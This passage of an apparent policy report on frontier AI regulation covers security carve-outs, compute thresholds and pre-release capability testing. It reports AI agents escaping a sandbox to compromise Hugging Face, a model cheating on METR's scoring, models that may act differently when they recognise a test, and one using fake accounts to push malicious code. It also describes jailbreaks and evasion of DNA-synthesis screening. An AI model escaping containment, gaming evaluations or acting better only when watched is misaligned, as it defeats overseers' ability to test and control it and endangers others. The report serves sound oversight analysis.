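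Of the seven explanations, competition probably accounts for most of the American omission of oversight and may account for part of the British one. In Australia, the better-documented causes are a view of AI as an industrial matter and a preference for existing law, which officials then applied to one use of AI at a time.

### Security and defence carve-outs

The Atlantic Council found that the most robust civilian frameworks for AI exclude military and related uses. The EU AI Act and South Korea's AI Basic Act both have such an exclusion. Australia put one in its strategy itself. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *National AI Plan* (2025) states that it "remains distinct from" the arrangements of the national security, defence, intelligence and law enforcement agencies.

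The plan's chapter on risk, *Keep Australians safe*, leaves "the most serious risks posed by AI" to the Department of Home Affairs, the intelligence agencies and the police. Home Affairs coordinates a group of agencies working on synthetic biology and AI, and the government's general crisis framework would apply to a major AI incident. The chapter assigns testing to the AI Safety Institute but does not specify who could act if a test showed that a model was dangerous.

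When a civilian AI policy exempts national security, extensive separate rules may cover it. In October 2024 the Biden administration issued a national security memorandum on AI that, according to the Atlantic Council, was almost exclusively concerned with frontier models. An accompanying framework prohibited some uses, including in the chain of decisions that leads to firing a nuclear weapon, and required agencies to assess risks before deploying AI. A classified annex covered sensitive matters such as countermeasures against hostile uses. None of this appeared in the civilian policy. But the restrictions applied to agencies' use of AI, so they would not cover a company that trained a dangerous model no agency used.

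Secrecy is difficult to test as an explanation because secret oversight should leave no public evidence. Intelligence agencies may well test models secretly, but secret powers over developers are less likely, since a democratic government usually needs a published law to compel a private company to act. Britain has capable intelligence agencies, yet Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee still found large gaps in November 2026. Its report *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists among them the lack of statutory powers for access to models, mandatory incident reporting and a power to stop.

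Carve-outs also leave military uses without civilian oversight. In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) argue that policymakers have concentrated on AI's hypothetical help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and have neglected how armed forces already use it for intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance. They cite Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, systems that they say facilitated a significant civilian death toll in Gaza through error-prone use of personal information.

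Khlaaf and colleagues acknowledge that none of the three is a general-purpose model, but they argue that the personal data in commercial models links those models to targeting. Developers train commercial models on huge amounts of personal information, and an attacker can extract some of it by querying a model, without having its parameters. The same information could help an army choose targets. Khlaaf and colleagues therefore want developers to remove personal data from training sets, and they suggest that military systems may need to be kept separate from commercial models. Their evidence on commercial models in targeting was weak in 2024, because much of it consisted of proposals and contractors' advertising. But they identified a real gap in oversight, because a government that tests only whether a model could help terrorists learns nothing about its own army's use of the same model.

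### The case for leaving oversight out

A strategy may be the wrong place for oversight rules. A duty to test models needs definitions, appeals and penalties, which belong in a law. This is a fair reason to leave oversight out if the government has such a law or is writing one, but it is less convincing otherwise, particularly since a strategy can name a responsible body in one sentence.

Existing law may also cover more AI risks than it seems to. In a letter later released by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026), the campaign group Australians for AI Safety pointed out to the Australian government that officials could already require safety screening of imported synthetic DNA by adding a condition to import permits under the Biosecurity Act 2015. This supports Ayres's view that sector laws can handle AI risks, but the campaigners wrote because the government had not used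 the power.

The fit is worse for cyber capabilities. The Strategist noted that Australia has one regulator for AI in medical devices and another for AI in aviation, but no one is responsible for the risks of general-purpose AI. The Lowy Institute's commentary *Australia bets old laws manage new AI risks* calls relying on old statutes a "structural gamble", because Ayres did not explain how the government would manage risks that span several areas of law.

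The best-known argument against restricting models comes from *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to spread through society gradually, as earlier general-purpose technologies did, and they want governments to deal with its misuse through "resilience" rather than "nonproliferation". Nonproliferation limits who can have powerful AI, for instance by licensing developers or banning open-weight models. Resilience prepares society to withstand attacks, whatever tools the attackers use.

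Part of the argument for leaving oversight out is practical. Many organisations already know how to build capable models, costs keep falling, and criminals can ignore licences. To keep restrictions effective, a government would have to make them harsher every few years. Terrorists who want a biological weapon also need materials and equipment, and controls on those work whether the instructions came from a chatbot or a library.

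The other part concerns how a state can justify restrictions. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from past accidents, but nobody has a comparable record for AI catastrophes, so estimates of their likelihood vary enormously. Narayanan and Kapoor think a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This objection applies to the Australian survey, whose figures are the personal judgements of 64 people.

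They also warn that restrictions could entrench large firms. If only a few companies may build powerful models, many products will depend on the same ones, and a single flaw will affect them all, much as worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Fewer outside researchers could study the models closely. The Productivity Commission's evidence on the GDPR suggests a similar effect, since compliance cost small firms proportionally more.

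A rule that covers only the largest developers would avoid much of this problem because it would exempt small firms. Having no rules can also concentrate power. No law specified who should get Mythos Preview, so Anthropic itself chose which defenders got access first.

Narayanan and Kapoor oppose licensing and limits on who may have a model, but they support transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes systems, mandatory reporting of harmful incidents, protection for whistleblowers and early warning systems. A government that cites their essay to justify leaving incident reporting out of its plans has misread it.

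### What the cyber events of 2026 did to each side's case

In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that automated tools for finding software flaws tend to favour defenders, and that restricting those tools would be counterproductive unless the balance changed. A year later, Mythos Preview was a serious test of this claim. Anthropic's partners used it to find thousands of severe flaws, which fits the argument well. But a discovered flaw stays dangerous until organisations install a patch, and many are slow to do so.

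Blank (2026), in *Anthropic Mythos*, expects the best-protected companies to become safer while weaker systems "stay unpatched for years". *The dual-use gap*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that an attacker can try one method on thousands of weak targets, while each small team or volunteer maintainer has to make a defence work in its own setting. Micah Steffenson of Idaho National Laboratory writes in *The cybersecurity treadmill has a speed limit* that people connected power grids, water systems and hospitals for efficiency and put off the security problems for decades.

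Kapoor and Narayanan, the two Princeton researchers, accept much of this in a second essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). They write that AI might upset the balance between attackers and defenders, that schools, hospitals and power grids will be at real risk, and that restricting access might help in the short run. They also consider voluntary evaluations before release a fairly mild measure that could give defenders time to prepare. But they oppose stronger controls, arguing that nuclear nonproliferation worked as well as it did because enriched uranium is hard to get, and that AI has no equivalent bottleneck.

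The remaining disagreement is largely about how much a few extra months help defenders. AISI estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks, which is roughly how long restricted access can help. A browser maker can fix a lot in that time, but a hospital with old equipment probably can't. Restricted access therefore mostly helps defenders who were already competent, and the others need the money and expertise that Kapoor and Narayanan recommend. This seems a good reason to restrict access and provide that support as well.

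Historical comparisons do not settle the debate over limiting AI. Kapoor and Narayanan compare limits on AI with the US government's attempts to control encryption software in the 1990s. The government eventually abandoned the effort, and the controls would have held back online commerce. Saxe, in *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*, draws the same lesson. But encryption mostly protects its user, whereas an exploit is used to break into someone else's computer. Kapoor and Narayanan also make a closer comparison, with fuzzers, which are programs that feed software masses of unusual inputs until it crashes. Fuzzers have found bugs at superhuman scale for years, anyone can download them, and they became a standard defensive tool. Unlike a fuzzer, Mythos Preview can also turn the crash into a working attack.

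In the past, developers have needed pressure to make their software more resilient. An article in Lawfare describes how companies and policymakers pushed Microsoft to improve the security of Windows. About 8,500 employees stopped working on new features for two months while security engineers retrained them. The result supports the case for improving software rather than restricting tools.

Resilience also needs planning that belongs in a national strategy. Kapoor and Narayanan say the government would have to pass laws, find money, coordinate agencies and warn hospitals and small businesses quickly. They admit that the US federal government is bad at this, and blame decades of accumulated vetoes and procedures. If they are right, a strategy that omits dangerous capabilities fails by their standards too, because it makes no one responsible for the defensive work.

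The summer's containment failures are harder to fit into Narayanan and Kapoor's framework. LawAI, a legal research organisation, notes that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and AISI all disclosed serious failures within a few weeks. In July, OpenAI agents escaped from a sandbox, an enclosure meant to isolate them, and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued in 2025 that a system would have to prove itself in less critical settings before anyone gave it access to consequential decisions, but these agents did damage from a setting that was supposed to be safe. The damage fell far short of the catastrophe the two had called speculative. Still, a government that waits until a model is released or a criminal misuses it would have noticed too late.

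The events of 2026 also weaken part of Khlaaf and colleagues' case. They described the feared capabilities as hypothetical and wrote that neural networks cannot solve tasks outside their training data. That is hard to reconcile with Mythos Preview's skill at writing exploits, which Anthropic had not trained it to do. The evidence on biological weapons remains as contested as before. Khlaaf and colleagues' complaint about military uses is, if anything, more relevant now, because an army could also use a model that can break into a hospital's network, and the carve-outs for military use still apply.

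## Which models the rules cover

Any law on frontier AI models needs a test developers can use to check whether it applies to them. Legislators in Europe, South Korea and several American states have mostly chosen training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Chinese regulators look at whether the public can use the service, and the White House has adopted a secret test of models' hacking ability.

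| Rules | Status in December 2026 | Authority | Models covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk | Duties since August 2, 2025; enforcement since August 2, 2026 | European Commission, through its AI Office | Over 10^25 FLOP, or by Commission decision |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 1, 2026 | State attorney general; Office of Emergency Services receives reports | Over 10^26 FLOP, with more duties if the developer's revenue exceeds $500 million |
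| New York's RAISE Act | In force from January 1, 2027 | State attorney general and a new office in the Department of Financial Services | Same as California |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | In force since January 22, 2026 | Ministry of Science and ICT | At least 10^26 FLOP, plus two further conditions |
| China's Interim Measures on generative AI | In force since August 15, 2023 | Cyberspace Administration of China, with other agencies | Public-facing services able to influence opinion |
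| US Executive Order 14409 | In effect since June 2, 2026; voluntary for developers | Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count | Models above a classified threshold of cyber capability |

Illinois will have a similar law from January 1, 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes it as modelled largely on California's and New York's. Congress could still override all three states' laws. A bipartisan draft from June proposed preempting state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026), and a Senate draft from September would also displace state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). In mid-November, Moses's *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (2026) still listed SB 53 as current law but noted that a Justice Department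 task force was targeting California's AI laws.

### Executive Order 14110

The 10^26 figure comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023, and which has since been revoked. The order defined a "dual-use foundation model" as one that is trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters and a wide range of uses, and performs very well at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards, and even if it needed slight modification to perform those tasks well.

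Applying this definition required testing the model first, so the order used compute as a stand-in. It required the Commerce Department to make companies report on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Companies had to describe their training plans, their protections against theft of the model's parameters, and their red-team results. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. In September 2024, the department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but never finalised it.

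President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, which ended the reporting duty. *Global AI Regulations for FAIR and Ethics in High-Risk Use Cases* (Sharma, Koysev and colleagues, 2026) describes the American approach since then as a mix of sector laws and voluntary guidance. California's legislators had already used the 10^26 figure in SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls SB 1047 a stricter version of SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025.

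### How each law draws its line

The EU AI Act classifies a general-purpose model as having "systemic risk" if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the Commission but may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. It considers factors such as the model's size, training data, benchmark results, autonomy and number of users.

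Europe is enforcing its rules for powerful models well before most of its rules for sensitive uses. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model developers on August 24, 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Act's rules for high-risk systems, which depend on how a system is used, have been delayed. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, gives the new dates as December 2027 for standalone systems and August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

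California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), sets a fixed threshold. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Anyone who trains such a model has some duties, including publishing basic facts about it. A "large frontier developer", which together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, must also publish a safety framework and follow it.

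New York adopted the same definitions after a negotiation. The governor signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025 and an amendment to it on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert by the law firm Wiley. As first passed, the act applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute for frontier models. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the amendment replaced this test with California's revenue test. The change makes compliance easier for companies that operate in both states, but spending on training is probably a better sign of what a company can build than its sales. A laboratory with billions from investors and no product yet would have met New York's old test but now has only the basic duties.

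South Korea's AI Basic Act imposes safety duties on systems above a compute threshold, which it leaves to a decree to set. The decree set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP and added that a system is covered only if it also uses state-of-the-art technology and poses a broad and serious risk to life, safety or basic rights. In January 2026 the ministry said it knew of no model, Korean or foreign, that met all three conditions. The Act separately regulates "high-impact" AI, a category that depends on how a system is used, as the EU's high-risk category does.

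China's Interim Measures set no compute threshold. A company that offers a generative AI service to the public in mainland China has to undergo a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities if the service can shape public opinion or mobilise people. As a result, regulators have a long list of ordinary chatbots, many of them far from the frontier. The Measures exempt companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public, so a Chinese company that built a model like Mythos Preview and kept it in-house, or gave it only to a few security firms, would probably not have to file it under these rules.

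### A worked example

Researchers usually estimate training compute with the formula C = 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. The 6 is the number of operations per parameter per token. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the model reads a token, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more operations. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for these models N includes only the parameters used.

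Suppose a company trains a model with 100 billion active parameters on 30 trillion tokens:

C = 6 × (1 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP

This is nearly twice the EU threshold but less than a fifth of California's. The company would have to meet the EU's systemic-risk duties, but SB 53 would not cover the model even if the company had trained it in California. To reach 10^26 operations, the company would need about 167 trillion tokens with the same number of parameters, or about 556 billion active parameters with the same data.

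The estimate leaves out reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a problem and training strengthens whatever worked. SB 53 counts this compute, so the company could add 8.2 × 10^25 operations, more than four times the original run, before the law applied. Outsiders would find this hard to check because companies often keep the size of their models and training runs secret.

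### How compute thresholds fail

According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), critics of SB 1047 expected its threshold to become obsolete. They argued that it might eventually cover routine models while missing small ones that had gained worrying capabilities through more efficient training. Missing these small models is the more serious problem for dual-use capabilities, and it can happen in several ways.

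One is distillation, which means training a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". MultiState's *The RAISE Act* notes that developers often use it to make cheaper versions of their flagship models, and that OpenAI has accused the Chinese developer DeepSeek of using it to learn from ChatGPT. Training a student with 10 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes only 6 × 10^23 FLOP, or 6% of the EU threshold. A recital in the AI Act partly addresses this problem by counting the compute used to generate synthetic training data. But if the 100-billion-parameter model above had written all 10 trillion tokens, at two operations per parameter per token, this would add just 2 × 10^24 FLOP, bringing the total to about a quarter of the threshold.

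New York's legislators tried to close this gap. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* explains that the original bill also covered any model distilled from a frontier model if the distillation used more than $5 million of compute. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has no such clause. A company that distils its own frontier model remains a frontier developer in both states, but its safety framework has to cover only its frontier models. California's legislators encouraged but did not require developers to report incidents involving other models.

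The thresholds also don't count compute used after training, although more of it made Mythos Preview better at AISI's simulated attacks. Those tests allowed up to 100 million tokens. For a model with 100 billion active parameters, processing that many takes roughly 2 × 10^19 operations, about a millionth of the training compute in the example. An attacker with a larger budget can therefore get more dangerous results from the same model without changing its legal status.

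Specialised biological models are another gap in the rules. Evo 2, a DNA model that the Arc Institute released in 2025, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about 9 trillion DNA letters, which implies about 2 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute. That is a fifth of the EU threshold and a fiftieth of California's, but about twenty times the threshold for biological models in Executive Order 14110. Lowering the general thresholds might not help, because SB 53 covers only models "designed for generality of output" and the EU duties apply only to general-purpose models. Evo 2 may well be harmless, and its developers chose to exclude viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants from the training data. However, none of the compute thresholds now in force would require the developer of such a model to do the same.

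The last gap appears when several developers build on one model. Suppose one company trains an open-weight model with 6 × 10^25 operations and another continues the training with 5 × 10^25 more. The total is 1.1 × 10^26 operations, which makes the result a frontier model under SB 53. But the law defines a frontier developer as someone who has personally used, or intends to use, enough compute to pass the threshold, and neither company has. On a plain reading, the model would have no frontier developer, so nobody would have duties for it. The European Commission handled this better in its July 2025 guidelines, which generally treat a company that modifies a model as its new provider if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute.

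SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the law's definitions, though only the legislature can change them. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. A compute threshold does well on the first two criteria, so the department may prefer to adjust the threshold rather than replace it with another measure.

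### Thresholds based on capability

A test of a model's capabilities would, if it worked, catch a dangerous student model or DNA model regardless of its training compute. But someone has to run the test, usually only after the developer has paid for training, whereas estimating compute takes a few minutes with a calculator.

The laws in California and New York use both compute and capability thresholds. Developers that train models above a compute threshold must write a safety framework describing the capability thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk. This combination seems sensible, but the companies set the capability thresholds themselves.

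US federal policy now relies on capability alone. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, requires agencies to create a classified benchmark for "advanced cyber capabilities" and set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. Developers of these models may then give the government early access. The order rules out using this process to create a mandatory licence.

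The order's wording excludes a model that could help design a pathogen but is mediocre at hacking. The framework that the White House completed in August may be broader. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of August 4 reported that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but defines neither term clearly. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of September 9 cited a source who said the definition basically amounted to the government telling companies "you know what I mean". The White House has not published the framework. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) found that the public and much of the industry did not know the thresholds, and that only a handful of companies had attended the briefing.

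If the test were published, developers could train their models to do well or badly on it, and a realistic test might reveal methods of attack that still work. These are good reasons to keep the test secret, but they are weaker for the general definition, which companies need in order to plan. Secrecy also makes errors harder to find. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside validation. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors while the agencies keep the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities and work with the agencies involved, so the government could get a second opinion without publishing the test.

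As written, the EU's design is the most complete because it combines a presumption that is easy to apply with a power to designate exceptions. However, the Commission can use that power on a small but dangerous model only if it learns about the model, and the developer of a model below the threshold has no duty to notify it.

### Open-weight models

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy the model, remove its safeguards or train it further. The Biden administration considered whether to restrict such releases. A study requested in Executive Order 14110 concluded in July 2024 that there was not enough evidence to justify restrictions, and recommended monitoring instead.

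The EU AI Act exempts free and open-source models from some documentation duties unless they have systemic risk. SB 53, the RAISE Act and South Korea's safety duties have no exemption for open weights. The two US laws define "deploy" as making a model available to others for use, modification or copying, which includes publishing its weights. The RAISE Act does exempt accredited universities in New York when they do academic research. In China, publishing weights probably doesn't count as a public service, but a company that builds a public chatbot on them has to follow the filing rules.

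The White House took the opposite approach and left open models out of its framework. According to Axios, the framework also states that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after their release. *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026) quotes Joseph Hoefer, an AI lobbyist, who said the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Kimi K3 or Qwen, two families of open models from China. The framework depends on companies wanting the US government's goodwill, which Chinese developers have little reason to seek. This explains why the framework can't reach Chinese models, but not why it excludes American ones. If the purpose is to find dangers before release, open models need review more than closed ones, because their developers can't withdraw them afterwards.

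Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) argues that the exclusion could become hard to defend if open models approach the cyber capabilities of closed ones. Open models are already fairly close. By AISI's estimate of the gap, a capability that the NSA finds in a closed model in spring could appear in a downloadable one by autumn.

Covering the original developer is also only a partial solution, since other people do much of the later work on an open model. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026 for *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*. Almost all had a model card, a document describing the model, but only 21% had a policy on acceptable uses. Most came with standard open-source licences, which leave little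 legal room to forbid harmful uses. Chae and colleagues point out that even when a policy is legally binding, the original developer often has no practical way to detect violations.

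## How a model is tested for dangerous capabilities before release

A capability threshold depends on a test of what the model can do. Developers, government institutes and independent organisations run these pre-deployment evaluations, mostly under voluntary agreements. They try to find out how much a model could help someone do serious harm, and how well its safeguards would prevent that.

### The steps of an evaluation

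Testers start by choosing a threat scenario, which specifies who might misuse the model, what they would be trying to do and which step would normally stop them. "AI helps hackers" is too vague to test. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses a narrower scenario, in which an attacker already has a foothold in a small company's undefended network and wants the model to take over the rest.

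The testers then turn the scenario into tasks with a clear result. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the "flag". Scoring is easy because the model either has the text or doesn't. Each exercise tests a narrow skill, such as taking a program apart to see how it works. In a cyber range, the model must combine many skills on a simulated network. In biology, testers use exam questions and harmless stand-ins for laboratory work.

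Once testers have access to the model, they try to draw out its full ability, which they call elicitation. They give it tools, try different instructions and let it process a lot of text. Weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is, because a criminal may work harder on it than the testers did. When AISI compares results over time, it limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task, a fortieth of what it allows on its ranges. It acknowledges that this limit understates what the models can do.

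Testers repeat each task because a model may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. They compare its success rate with the rates of human experts or earlier models, or with a threshold that the developer or a regulator set in advance. AISI timed experts on more than a third of its short cyber tasks and used experts' time estimates for the rest. Finally, the testers check the model's safeguards, usually with a separate set of tasks, and write a report, which the developer often has the right to review before publication.

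### What each level of access reveals

| Access | What a tester can find out | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat or programming interface | How the product responds to its users | Abilities behind a refusal |
| A version without safeguards | What a thief, or a user who got past the safeguards, could do with the model | How hard it is to get past the safeguards |
| The model's raw reasoning | Some signs of cheating, or of recognising a test | Anything the model does not write down |
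| Internal records, systems and staff | What happened during training, and how well the company watches its own models | Whatever the company leaves out of the agreement |
| The weights | Whether further training brings out hidden abilities, and what happens inside the network | How the model behaves within the company's own systems |

The second row makes a large difference in biology. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its limited release in June 2026. One task in SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* was to design genetic sequences that would get past the screening tools of companies that sell synthetic DNA. The planned launch version refused. A "railfree" version, without filters or trained refusals, got past one commercial screening program on the large majority of attempts, using a known method that would be inconvenient for a criminal.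 A tester with only the launch version would have recorded no successes and might have concluded that the model lacked the ability.

METR, a US nonprofit that evaluates AI models, also had access to a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without guardrails and to its raw chain of thought, the working that a model writes out before it answers. When METR (2026) tried to measure the model's ability on software tasks, the result depended heavily on how it detected and treated a scoring problem, which according to R&D World was cheating bad enough that METR could not produce a single number. Testers would find it harder to tell an honest solution from a shortcut without the raw chain of thought.

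Giving auditors more access to a model has diminishing returns for some purposes. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks to act as auditors. They varied how much of a model each auditor could see, how many queries it could make and how large the auditor was. In one experiment, the auditors had to detect lies told by four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Seeing the internal layer nearest the output helped a lot, but seeing deeper layers added little. More access was not always better for kinds of lies the auditors had not trained on. In another experiment, which tested whether a model treated two groups differently, extra queries and larger auditors mattered more than access.

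None of these experiments measured a dangerous capability, so they are only a rough guide to testing for one. Goyal and colleagues also cite an experiment that supports giving testers deep access. A team with a model's weights and training data found the model's hidden objective, while a team limited to the ordinary interface did not.

### What a small number of trials can prove

Suppose a model fails at a task 60 times in a row. Let p be its true chance of success on each attempt. The chance of 60 straight failures is (1 − p)^60. To find the highest success rate that the result leaves open at 95% confidence, set this chance equal to 5%:

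(1 − p)^60 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

A model that never succeeded in 60 trials could still have a success rate as high as about 5%. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives a quick estimate of this upper limit.

A low success rate can be enough for an attacker who keeps trying. If each attempt has a 2% chance and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is:

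1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 0.87, or 87%

The next table combines the two calculations. It shows how little a short run of failures says about a persistent attacker.

| Trials, all failures | Highest success rate still possible at 95% confidence | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | Over 99.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 99% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |

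Real attempts aren't fully independent. A model that lacks a necessary piece of knowledge will fail every time, while an attacker who learns from each failure will do better than the formula predicts. The attacker also has to recognise a success. An exploit either gives access to the target computer or doesn't, so a program can check thousands of attempts overnight. Checking a single recipe for a pathogen could take weeks of laboratory work. A 2% success rate is therefore much more worrying for cyber tasks than for biological ones.

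### Measuring hacking ability

The first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested took over a simulated company network in 3 of 10 attempts. At 95% confidence, its true success rate on that network could be anywhere from 7% to 65%. A newer version later succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, which gives a range of 26% to 88%. The two ranges overlap so much that these runs alone don't prove the model had improved.

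A second range, Cooling Tower, is better evidence of improvement. It simulates an attack on operational technology, the computers that run industrial equipment. The first version of the model never completed it, but AISI found that the newer version did in 3 of 10 attempts. The first version's failure revealed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment because, as AISI noted at the time, the model got stuck on the range's ordinary office computers.

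AISI tracks progress over several years with a "time horizon", the length of task that a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long a human expert would need. With 80% reliability and 2.5 million tokens per task, the horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, was 16 minutes. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier it had estimated a doubling time of 8 months. Leaving out any one model changes the February estimate only slightly, to between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

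Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat the trend by so much that AISI could no longer measure them properly. Only six of its short tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time. Such a test is saturated, meaning it shows that a model can do the hardest tasks but not how much more it can do. Without the token limit, success rates were so high that AISI could not calculate a time horizon. It is now building harder ranges with active defences, which would also show whether the models can succeed against a company that actively defends itself.

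### Measuring help with biology

SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol in three ways. Four sets of difficult questions covered biological research and laboratory work. Three sets of longer tasks required the model to plan, write code and use scientific software. SecureBio's own experts in virology, molecular biology and bioinformatics questioned the railfree version at length.

The model outscored every human expert on all four sets of questions, and every model that SecureBio had previously tested on three of them. The largest gain was on World-Class Bio, which tests knowledge that only a handful of specialists have. It scored 68% there, about nine percentage points above GPT-5.5. When it had to rebuild published biological AI tools from the papers describing them, its versions reached 82% of the originals' performance on average. It refused the highest-level planning steps of a protein-design task,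 so its score on that task doesn't show its full ability.

In the conversations, the experts found that GPT-5.6 Sol gave meaningful help with dual-use tasks but still needed human judgement and perspective. Because the experts already knew the field, this result doesn't show whether a novice could follow the model's advice, spot its mistakes and carry out the work.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 found that non-experts were almost five times more likely to write a feasible plan for recovering a virus in the laboratory with AI models than with only the internet. A feasible plan is better evidence of danger than an exam score, though no pre-release test measures how many people would try to carry out such a plan.

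### Testing the safeguards

A dangerous ability matters less if the model reliably refuses to use it for criminals. SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol's refusals with BioTIER, a set of harmless, dual-use and high-risk biology questions. The model answered 99% of the harmless questions correctly but refused only 66% of the high-risk ones, while the best models refuse over 90%. SecureBio ran this test after OpenAI had given the model to its first trusted customers, so the result came too late to affect that release.

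In its system card for GPT-5.6, which describes the model's safety tests, OpenAI argues that severe harm requires a chain of successful steps and that its safeguards put barriers throughout the chain. It also uses automated systems to look for unsafe patterns across several conversations. BioTIER measures responses to individual questions, so it doesn't measure how well these later barriers work. But the first barrier failed in a third of cases, so much of the protection has to come from the later ones.

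Refusal rates also provide little information about jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. AISI's Trends Report documents a universal jailbreak, one that works on many different harmful requests, for every system AISI tested. But the time its experts needed to find one for biological misuse rose about 40-fold, from minutes to several hours, between two models released six months apart. Time is a better measure than pass or fail here, because every model would have failed.

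CAISI's evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, published in September 2025, found much weaker safeguards than in the American models tested. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Software agents built on it were also 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions that an attacker had planted in the material they were working with. The best DeepSeek model was also less capable than the best American model, which solved over 20% more of the software and cyber tasks.

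DeepSeek publishes its weights, so CAISI did not need the company's permission to run these tests. But it could run them only after anyone else could download the models. Users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards, so its capability scores are a better guide to risk than its refusals. The 2025 scores are now out of date.

### Why a good result can mislead

External testers have often received the final version of a model shortly before its public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because some of the most severe risks arise while the developer is using the model internally before release. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during development, so a test of the final version could not have prevented the break-in. A short testing window also gives testers little time to build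 harder tasks when a model scores near the maximum on the existing ones. Results can also go out of date when a model changes without a new product being released, as happened when AISI received the newer version of Mythos Preview.

A model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI agree that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in a repeated cyber test, but disagree on whether the reason was improved training or awareness of the test. The scores alone can't show which explanation is right, because both would produce the same good behaviour.

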